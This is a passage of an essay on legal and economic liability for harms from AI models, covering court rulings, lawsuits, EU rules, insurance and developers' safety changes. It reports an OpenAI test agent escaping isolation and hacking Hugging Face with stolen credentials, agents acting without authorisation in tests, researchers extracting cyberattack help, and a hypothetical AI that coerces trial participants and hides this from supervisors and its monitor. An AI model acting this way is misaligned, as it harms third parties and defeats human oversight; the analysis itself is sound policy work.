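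German law normally requires a search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because it can't investigate every page it lists. The Munich judges would not extend this rule to AI summaries, because Google can compare its own text with the pages behind it. It had failed to do so even after the publisher complained in February. A duty limited to obvious cases would also leave some victims with nobody to sue, since the linked pages don't contain the false claims. Because the words were Google's own, the judges also denied it the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to hosts. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that such liability would make AI in search impossible, but they offered no evidence.

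The publisher won an injunction and no damages. German law doesn't require proof of fault for an injunction, and Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. This gives Google a strong reason to correct reported errors and a weaker one to prevent them. Google said it would appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

A Berlin court took a different view on June 1. A perfume company had complained about AI summaries on imitations of its scents, and the court refused to treat the summaries as the search operator's own commercial statements. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes this ruling as closer to the traditional line between authors and intermediaries. The two rulings may be compatible, because the perfume company's trademark and competition claims depended on whether the operator was advertising, while the publisher's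 claim depended on who had made the statement.

Schneier (2026) estimates in *AI and Liability* that Google produces 16,000 wrong AI summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. That assumes a summary on every search, and most errors defame nobody. But the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing in Ontario over a summary that allegedly identified him as a sex offender. Schneier wants the law to treat an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it. A Canadian tribunal did something similar in 2024 when it made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

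### Copying in the output

A copyright owner must show that the output reproduces protected expression from their work. Direct infringement doesn't require carelessness or intent, but the parties can dispute whether the developer or the user did the copying. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. In November 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the copying and liable for damages. The users might have carried more of the blame if they had needed elaborate prompts to extract the lyrics.

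Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, which VandeHei and Allen call the biggest in copyright history, concerned pirated books the company had collected, not anything its models wrote.

### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that moderated nothing would have been safer. Congress removed this penalty on moderation with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Facebook is therefore not liable for a user's defamatory post, whereas a newspaper would be liable for printing a defamatory letter from a reader. The protection does not cover copyright claims or federal crimes.

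The word "another" causes the difficulty for AI. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, which seems to include a company whose model wrote the false sentence. The opposing argument is that the user's prompt also shaped the sentence. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat user and model as co-creators, according to the magazine Reason. Jess Miers, another scholar quoted there, finds it hard to justify liability when the company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately bypassed them.

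American courts have so far applied Section 230 according to what the AI did. In 2024 a federal court in California held that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court decided two cases about Facebook ads that had lured people into buying worthless Chinese shares. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's advertising tool had generated some of the false text and images, and he held that Section 230 did not protect Meta against that claim.

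He dismissed *Bouck* in June. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write false statements that led people to buy shares, this was a securities case, and a 1998 federal law bars such class actions under state law. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the argument that got the plaintiffs past Section 230 also led to the dismissal. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July. Tia Evans bought robes, not shares, so the 1998 law would not bar her case. If she could show that Meta's tool had written part of the ad, the March reasoning would help her, though she would still have to prove that Meta was at fault.

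Section 230 also became less useful to hosts on August 10, when the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that it is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt argues that the law's main benefit was ending weak cases early. A platform may now have to pay for a longer defence even when it would win.

### Suits by the states

State consumer-protection law lets an attorney general act for people whose individual losses are too small to take to court. The state must usually show that a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, but often doesn't have to prove each consumer's losses. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and also alleges negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public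 safety risks* (2026).

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge, Bernard and Hendrix write, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. All nine suits are in their early stages. Because the alleged wrong is what the company told its customers, a developer can lower its risk by promising less, without making the model safer. Penalties also normally go to the state, so a harmed person who wasn't a customer gets money only if the state asks for it on their behalf.

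Public nuisance is broader. The state must show that a company unreasonably interferes with a right the whole public shares, such as health or safety. A court can then order the company to stop or to pay for the clean-up. Clean-up payments make the doctrine relevant to harms spread thinly over many people, but courts disagree about whether public nuisance applies to products. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to deal with lead paint in California homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against an opioid maker, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products.

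### The Hugging Face break-in

California is now using both kinds of claim over an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing an AI agent in an environment that should have been isolated. The agent escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no part in the test. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so there was no customer to share the blame.

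A public interest law group sued OpenAI on September 29 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to stop the company's agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Iowa's October complaint includes a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

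California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and that it misled the public about its safeguards. He wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost, and to pay $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, though, and Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

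Hugging Face has not brought any of these suits. Its most natural claim would be under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which unusually counts the cost of responding to a break-in, including staff time, as a loss. In August the Ninth Circuit held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under this law. Techdirt notes that it is hard to decide which person. Hugging Face would also have to show intent, which is difficult if the agent chose its own target. The law doesn't help curl's maintainers, because anyone may send them a report.

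### The new European rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, but the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Models already on sale by that date stay under the old rules, although a substantial update probably counts as a new product.

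A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking foreseeable misuse into account. The maker of a component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component caused the defect. A patient injured by a faulty medical app could therefore claim compensation from the app's maker or from the developer of the model inside it. The two companies can divide the cost by contract, but that contract can't take away the patient's claim.

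The directive also makes claims easier to prove, since a claimant would otherwise have to explain how a model with billions of parameters went wrong. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut either presumption.

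Only human beings can claim under the directive, so Deezer, H&M and Wikipedia's foundation could not. It covers death, injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so Evans could not recover her $200 this way. It covers software but not the information in a digital file, and lawyers will probably argue about which of these a chatbot's answer is.

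The hours that a maintainer spends on false bug reports, or a moderator on removing AI videos, would therefore almost certainly not count as damage. But a moderator with diagnosed post-traumatic stress from AI-made abuse videos would have a recognised kind of damage, and so would a girl who became clinically depressed because of a deepfake of her. Each would still have to show that the image generator was defective and that this defect, not only the person who used it, caused the illness. Free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

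In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law that would have helped some of the people whom the directive leaves out. This AI Liability Directive would have made ordinary fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims by companies and for financial loss where national law allows them. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those claimants must now rely on national laws, which differ across the EU's 27 countries.

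### Proposals in Washington

In September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when the models are misused. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports their argument that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

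Other politicians want to limit what the states can do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Kevin Frazier had supported. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress has not enacted an override. The suits against OpenAI rest mostly on general rules about deception, nuisance and defective products, so an override limited to AI laws would not end them. A broader one could, and federal law currently gives most third parties no claim to replace them.

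### Who can claim from whom

The table lists the claims that seem realistic today for the people who bear each of the four harms. It includes the specific laws on spam and deepfakes.

| Harm | Who pays | Claims against the developer | Claims against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and phishing | Mailbox providers, recipients, banks | Very weak: the loss is mostly time or money, and a fraudster chose to send the message | Providers can sue the sender under the CAN-SPAM Act; fraud victims can sue the fraudster, if they find him |
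| Code and bug reports | Maintainers | None for reading time; a hacking claim is possible if a developer's own agent breaks in | Almost none, but a project can ban the sender |
| Platform content | Platforms, artists, shoppers, people whom a summary defames | Defamation or copyright for the person concerned; very little for moderation costs | Platforms can enforce their terms against uploaders; shoppers can sue a platform if its own AI helped to write the ad |
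| Deepfakes | The person shown | Pending suits over Grok; complaints under the EU ban; an EU product claim for diagnosed illness, so far untested | The person who posted the image; in California, suppliers that knowingly keep serving a deepfake site |

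## Why liability may never reach the developer

Someone with a legal claim against a developer still has to find out whose model caused the harm, win the case and collect the money. The bill that a developer can expect is therefore

expected bill = H × i × w × f

where H is the harm, i is the chance that someone identifies the model, w is the chance that a claim then succeeds, and f is the fraction of the award that the developer can and must pay. Suppose a model's outputs cause $1,000,000 of harm, with chances of 0.2 and 0.3 and a full share of 1. The expected bill is $60,000, or 6% of the harm. In the inequality C < s × L, this 6% is the part of s that comes from lawsuits. A developer with no other reason to care won't pay more than $60,000 for a safeguard that would prevent the whole loss.

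Courts could in theory make up for the missing 94% by awarding about 17 times the harm, which would bring the expected bill back to $1,000,000. American courts sometimes add punitive damages when a defendant has harmed many people who will never sue. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate defendants whom nobody can find from defendants who can't pay, which earlier scholars had treated as one problem. A bigger award can deter a developer that usually escapes notice, but it has no effect on one that couldn't have paid the smaller award.

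### Losses too small to sue over

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a claim is worth bringing only if the loss times the chance of winning, w, exceeds the legal costs. If a case costs $15,000 and has a 30% chance of success, the loss has to be more than $50,000. One victim who had lost $1,000,000 would sue. If 5,000 shoppers had instead lost $200 each, about as much as Tia Evans did, each claim would be worth $60 on average and nobody would go to court alone. They could try a class action, but their cases would need to have a lot in common, and the shoppers may have seen different ads from different sellers.

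Some harm affects so many people so slightly that nobody has a legal claim. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main way to regulate advanced AI, but concedes that it can't deal with political disinformation or election interference.

### Tracing an output to a model

Evans would also have to find out whose model made the robe video. Harry Chang made his supplement ad with four tools, and a finished clip usually carries no reliable sign of its origin. A watermark can help if the developer adds one and nobody removes it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that when an attacker uses AI to find a security flaw and write malware, the victim may never learn that AI played a part. Developers that run models on their own servers may have logs that would show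 whether their model was used, but the victim has to know which company to ask.

In 1980 California's highest court dealt with a similar problem in the case of a woman who blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. She couldn't tell which company had made the pills. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market, and each would have to pay according to its market share unless it could show that it hadn't made the pills.

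Market-share liability for AI would do more to compensate victims than to prevent harm. A developer with 20% of the market would pay a fifth of the harm from everybody's models, so a safeguard that prevented $1,000,000 of harm would save the developer only $200,000. Its incentive would be the same as if victims could trace harmful outputs to it one time in five. Courts first applied the rule to makers of DES, a drug whose pills were practically identical, whereas some AI models have much better safeguards than others.

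Even a victim who identifies the model has to show that it made a difference, which is hard when the fraudster could have used a competitor's model instead.

### Open-weight models

Harm from open-weight models is even harder to trace, because their developers have no record of how people use them. If the chance of tracing falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the developer's expected liability in the example drops from $60,000 to $6,000.

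Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of its Llama 4 model. He sees no realistic claim against Meta when the chain of events is longer, for example if Chinese labs learn from Llama, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's rushed model then harms someone. He therefore suggests governments may need to regulate open releases directly.

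Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, defend open models, arguing that determined people already get round closed models' safeguards, while open weights let outsiders find flaws, build defences and learn from many more uses. They accept that deliberate misuse could sometimes be worse with open models, and call the overall balance an empirical question, though they expect it to favour openness. Their argument concerns how much harm occurs, not who pays for it.

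### Developers that can't pay

A developer may also be judgment-proof, meaning its assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986) modelled such companies in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a start-up's model has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million loss, and a $100,000 safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth buying for society because it prevents an expected loss of $250,000. But if the start-up has only $15 million to lose, the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by just $75,000, which is less than the safeguard costs.

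Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the start-up 0.5% of $15 million, or $75,000, so the start-up doesn't buy it. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so the safeguard saves the start-up the full 1%, or $150,000, and the start-up buys it. Shavell shows more generally that strict liability leads to too little care whenever a company's assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, while negligence does so only when assets are below a lower threshold. His argument for strict liability, that it makes people do less of a risky activity, is therefore weaker for small developers.

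The largest developers can pay for ordinary harms. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, enough to pay nearly all of almost any court award over an advertisement or a false summary. But Anthropic warned investors in the same filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

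Large companies facing mass claims have often gone bankrupt and left victims with "pennies on the dollar", as *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* puts it. Once the harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to prevent even greater harm. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people.

### Punitive damages for near misses

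Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It tricks and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

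*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a follow-up post, describes the aim as making developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. A $2 billion award achieves this only if every equally dangerous deployment ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion. Anthropic could pay that, but a start-up couldn't pay even $2 billion.

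American law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks courts or lawmakers could change both rules. The limit on the size of awards would be harder to change because it comes from the Constitution. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, but Weil's example requires an award of 200 times the compensation. At nine times, the participants would receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the expected harm from the catastrophe.

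A jury would also have to estimate the 0.2% figure. If it chose 0.02% instead, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. This is a fair defence of using estimates, but opposing lawyers could easily present figures a hundred times apart.

The proposal also depends on small accidents happening before large ones. Readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his longer article, worried that companies would learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this risk and would award higher damages when the measures that prevent the small harm would also prevent the large one.

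Near misses already seem common for one type of risk, AI models acting without authorisation. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests that the UK AI Security Institute described in August. But courts can award punitive damages only if someone sues. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agent's actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defences. OpenAI has not agreed, and Hugging Face has not sued. An engineered virus might cause harm without any near miss first.

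In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball writes that he believes liability does little to prevent extreme harms because managers tend to avoid thinking about such large costs. Weil would address this by requiring insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer has to convince an insurer to cover the model before deploying it.

### How contracts move the cost

Even a solvent developer that loses in court may not bear the cost. Suppose a company builds medical software on a developer's model and pays $24,000 a year for access. The software harms a patient, and a court orders the developer to pay her $300,000 and the software company to pay her $700,000. If the contract has an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's agreement, and it covers this claim, the software company must also reimburse the developer for the $300,000, so f in the formula falls to zero. If the software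 company blames the model for the error, it can recover at most the $24,000 it paid the developer that year.

CSIS reports that other leading developers offer comparable terms and even large companies accept them because only a few developers sell the most capable models. Ball notes that makers of physical products used similar disclaimers until American courts stopped enforcing them, but software companies can still rely on theirs.

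The main exception is copyright, where Anthropic and Google protect business customers much as OpenAI and Microsoft do. According to CSIS, these promises don't cover injury, defamation, discrimination or fraud. Developers presumably offer them because a business that publishes a copied picture could be sued itself and would otherwise hesitate to buy. This is the kind of bargain Coase's argument predicts.

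The subject of a deepfake has no such promise, and neither do curl's maintainers or Evans. The copyright promises also exclude people who use a chatbot on a personal plan, even though they have accepted the developer's terms. Small businesses may owe the developer an indemnity that they can't afford.

### What insurers have done since 2025

Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays if they injure or defame someone or damage property. Policies written before generative AI generally cover it because they don't mention it. In 2025, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.

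Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed to use ISO's exclusions or their own versions by April. A review of state filings counted 2,369 exclusion records in force in 49 states by mid-year. Regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests, according to CSIS. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might lose its cover because of a plaintiff's allegation alone.

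A filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use that option. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expects that nobody will know how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies come up for renewal. In August, the state-approved market had no replacement for companies that lose cover, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it.

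When insurance policies exclude harm caused by AI, small deployers have less money to pay damages. Victims then collect less, and the deployers' promises to indemnify the developer are worth less, so some of the cost may move back to the developer.

Specialist insurers have begun to sell AI policies. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover for hallucinations and other failures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million, and its customers include ElevenLabs, whose tool provided the voice in Chang's ad. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

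Insurers keep these limits low partly because one faulty model could harm thousands of their customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it pays about $100 million a year and almost never more than $140 million. If a fault in one shared model causes all the losses together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss in one year.

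### Whether premiums reward safer models

Insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a developer expects to pay $60,000 for harm, and a $10,000 safeguard would halve the harm. Without insurance, the safeguard saves the developer $30,000, so the developer buys it. If an insurer charges a $60,000 premium but can verify the safeguard, the premium drops to $30,000 and the developer still buys it. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium stays the same and the developer has no reason to buy the safeguard, at least until its claims record affects the price. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion about compulsory insurance, which is a problem for Weil's proposed requirement.

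The record of cyber insurance is discouraging. Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers relied mostly on questionnaires and set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security often didn't lower the premium. Insurers also feared that inspecting customers too closely would drive them away. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favourable, crediting insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can easily ask whether a company uses a particular login method but can't easily judge its security as a whole.

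AI models are harder to inspect than login systems. CSIS cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that insurers can't evaluate the most advanced models, partly because developers restrict access to them. Still, Munich Re agrees on an error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse, and Beazley asks about a company's AI controls before offering cover. These arrangements could reward safer systems, but there is little evidence yet that developers with better safeguards pay lower premiums.

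An insurer also has no reason to charge for harm that its customer will never have to pay for. In comments to a Californian working group, Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore warned that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. If victims of a developer's deepfakes can't sue, the developer could insure against their losses very cheaply, and the price wouldn't reflect how much harm the deepfakes do.

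### Liability as a service

Catalini and colleagues expect companies to start selling protection against liability along with AI. In their model, AI makes work cheap to produce, but people still need time to check it. A company that uses AI agents chooses its checking budget, B, to minimise

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L

where C(B) is the cost of checking, L is the amount of work the agents do, s_v is the share that the company can verify, τ is roughly the share of unchecked work that turns out as intended, and ℓ is what the company pays for each bad result.

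Suppose agents do 1,000 tasks, the company verifies 40% of them, and one unchecked task in ten goes wrong. That leaves 60 bad results, and verifying 70% would leave 30. If each bad result costs a stranger $100 and the company has to pay all of it, the extra checking saves the company $3,000. If only 6% of the harm reaches the company, as in the earlier example, ℓ is $6 and the saving is $180. When ℓ is close to zero, the company hardly checks anything.

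Catalini and colleagues predict that if the law makes failures expensive, companies will compete less on what their agents can do and more on how well they can guarantee the results. They call the product an "indemnified outcome". A simple example would be a finished tax return with a promise to pay any penalty for mistakes. A few large firms might dominate, because selling these guarantees would take enough capital to cover failures and good data for checking the work. The prediction is theoretical, though Munich Re's performance policies and the copyright promises already work in a similar way.

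But these guarantees protect the buyer. The robe seller would not have paid extra for a promise to compensate Evans. Catalini and colleagues accept that the market would have no reason to check for such losses until governments made companies bear them, through strict liability or compulsory insurance.

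## What has made developers spend on prevention

Courts have hardly ever made a developer pay for harm done by its model's outputs, yet some developers have changed a product within hours of a complaint. The table lists eight changes since 2024, grouped by the pressure that seems to have mattered most. In every case the developer acted before any court had ordered it to pay.

| Main pressure | Trigger | Who bore the harm, or would have | Delay | Change |
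|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | October 2024: Sewell Setzer's family sues Character.AI over his suicide | Young users and their families | Same day | Blocks on sexual conversations with minors |
| Lawsuit | August 26, 2025: Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI over his suicide | Young users and their families | 34 days | Parental controls in ChatGPT |
| Regulators | September 2025: the FTC opens an inquiry into chatbots and children | Young users and their families | About seven weeks | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s |
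| Regulators, reportedly after a business partner's warning | June 12, 2026: the US government orders Anthropic to block foreign access to two models | Possible victims of cyberattacks | Soon after the order | Anthropic suspends both models, later restoring them |
| Publicity | 2025: Reuters reports on Meta's internal rules for chatbots | Children | By October 2025 | Meta announces parental controls for 2026 |
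| Publicity | September 30, 2025: OpenAI launches its Sora 2 video app and rights holders object | Owners of films and characters | 3 days | OpenAI promises to ask owners first |
| Publicity | October 31, 2025: a US senator publishes a letter to Google | The senator | Hours | Google withdraws Gemma from AI Studio |
| Developer's own judgement | April 2026: Anthropic finds that a new model is very good at hacking | Anyone who relies on vulnerable software | Before release | Access for selected organisations only |

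### After a lawsuit

Character.AI introduced its blocks on sexual conversations with minors on the day the Setzer family sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Designing and testing such measures takes more than a day, so the work must have begun earlier. Their son's death may have prompted it, or the company may have known that a suit was coming. The filing itself probably affected only when the company announced the measures.

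OpenAI took longer. On the day the Raines sued, it publicly promised to do better at helping people in crisis, according to Belanger's *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage* (2025). It announced parental controls a week later and launched them on September 29. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and switch off voice, memory and image generation. Linked accounts get less graphic content and less sexual, romantic or violent role-play. If the software detects signs that a teenager may harm themselves, a small team of trained people reviews the case and can alert the parents, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). OpenAI pays for the reviewers, but parents do part of the work, since the settings protect only teenagers who agree to link their accounts or whom OpenAI can identify as minors by other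 means.

OpenAI has described these steps as part of a continuing series of safety updates. A company that issues updates often will issue some of them shortly after a lawsuit by chance. If it announced one every 60 days on average, at random times, the chance that at least one would fall within 34 days of any given date would be

1 − e^(−34/60) ≈ 43%

Chance is a weaker explanation here because the controls dealt with the problem the Raines complained of. But a death that leads to a lawsuit also leads to news stories and questions from officials, and any of these could have caused the change. OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the controls. Both were reviewing its plan to restructure as a for-profit company, which it completed in late October, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025). OpenAI therefore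 had good reason to satisfy them even if the Raines had not sued.

Companies' stated motives don't settle the question either. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, it cited news reports and regulators' questions. Futurism noticed that the announcement never mentioned the lawsuits, which a defendant has a reason to leave out. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo explain that a plaintiff's lawyers may use a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) adds that state courts differ in their rules on such evidence, and that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a case. A lawsuit can therefore delay a safety improvement as well as prompt one.

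### Regulators and a business partner

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors took effect on November 25, 2025, after a transition period in which they were limited to two hours a day. By then a judge had let the Setzer case proceed, two Texas families had sued, and the FTC was questioning seven companies, including OpenAI, about chatbots and children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). About 10% of the company's 20 million users were minors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Character.AI presumably thought that letting these two million users continue would cost it more than barring them, although teenagers probably bring in less money than adults.

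The ban removed a risky group of customers but did not necessarily make the chatbots safer for anyone else. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called it a good first step, but said the features that make users emotionally dependent were still there and affect adults too. She also said the company had not explained how it would check ages, or considered how suddenly losing the chatbots might affect teenagers who depended on them.

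Regulators have the most influence when they can shut a company out of a market, as when whole countries blocked Grok. The US government used a similar power against Anthropic in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for approved users. Three days later, the government ordered it to block foreign access to both. According to TechYes' *Anthropic fable mythos ban ai shutdown* (2026), the order followed conversations between the White House and Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, about researchers who had got Fable 5 to provide information useful for cyberattacks. If the report is right, a large business partner did help to force a change, but through the government rather than its own contract.

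Customers like Amazon may well win other safeguards in private negotiations, which leave no public record, but they would mostly ask for protection against their own losses.

### Publicity

Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, shows how a default setting can decide who has to check for copyrighted characters. At launch, copyright owners had to tell OpenAI if they did not want their characters in its videos, so studios had to look for those characters themselves. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA said that rights holders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News, 2025). Under an opt-in rule, OpenAI has to keep a character out until the owner agrees, so OpenAI has to do the work of recognising characters such as SpongeBob.

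Three days after the launch, Sam Altman announced the switch in *Sora update #1*, but only as a promise to give rights holders more detailed control "soon". Three days later, the Motion Picture Association complained in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that infringing videos were still spreading, and said that preventing them was OpenAI's job. The publicity worked partly because a lawsuit was a credible threat. The studios had not sued OpenAI over Sora, but some had recently sued other makers of image and video generators, and OpenAI was already defending several copyright cases.

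Google responded even more quickly to Senator Marsha Blackburn. Gemma, one of Google's open-weight models, had invented allegations of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed it from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, hours after she published her letter. Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, thinks the two events were connected. According to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), Google said Gemma was not meant for factual questions from consumers and left the model available to developers.

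The removal changed nothing for people who already had the model. Blackburn wrote again in November that hundreds of applications were using Gemma's weights and that Google had no control over them. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), a press release from her office, adds that Gemini, Google's main model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. Blackburn took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the problem. One question is weak evidence, because a larger model may simply know more about a senator, but it does suggest that Google had put more effort into the product its own customers use.

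It is less clear what led Meta to act. Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples permitting this were inaccurate and that it had removed them. It later announced that parents would be able to block AI characters, but by then the FTC was also asking questions.

### The developer's own judgement

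Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company could complain about it. In April 2026 it gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* states that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. The aim was to let defenders repair them before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated to open-source security groups.

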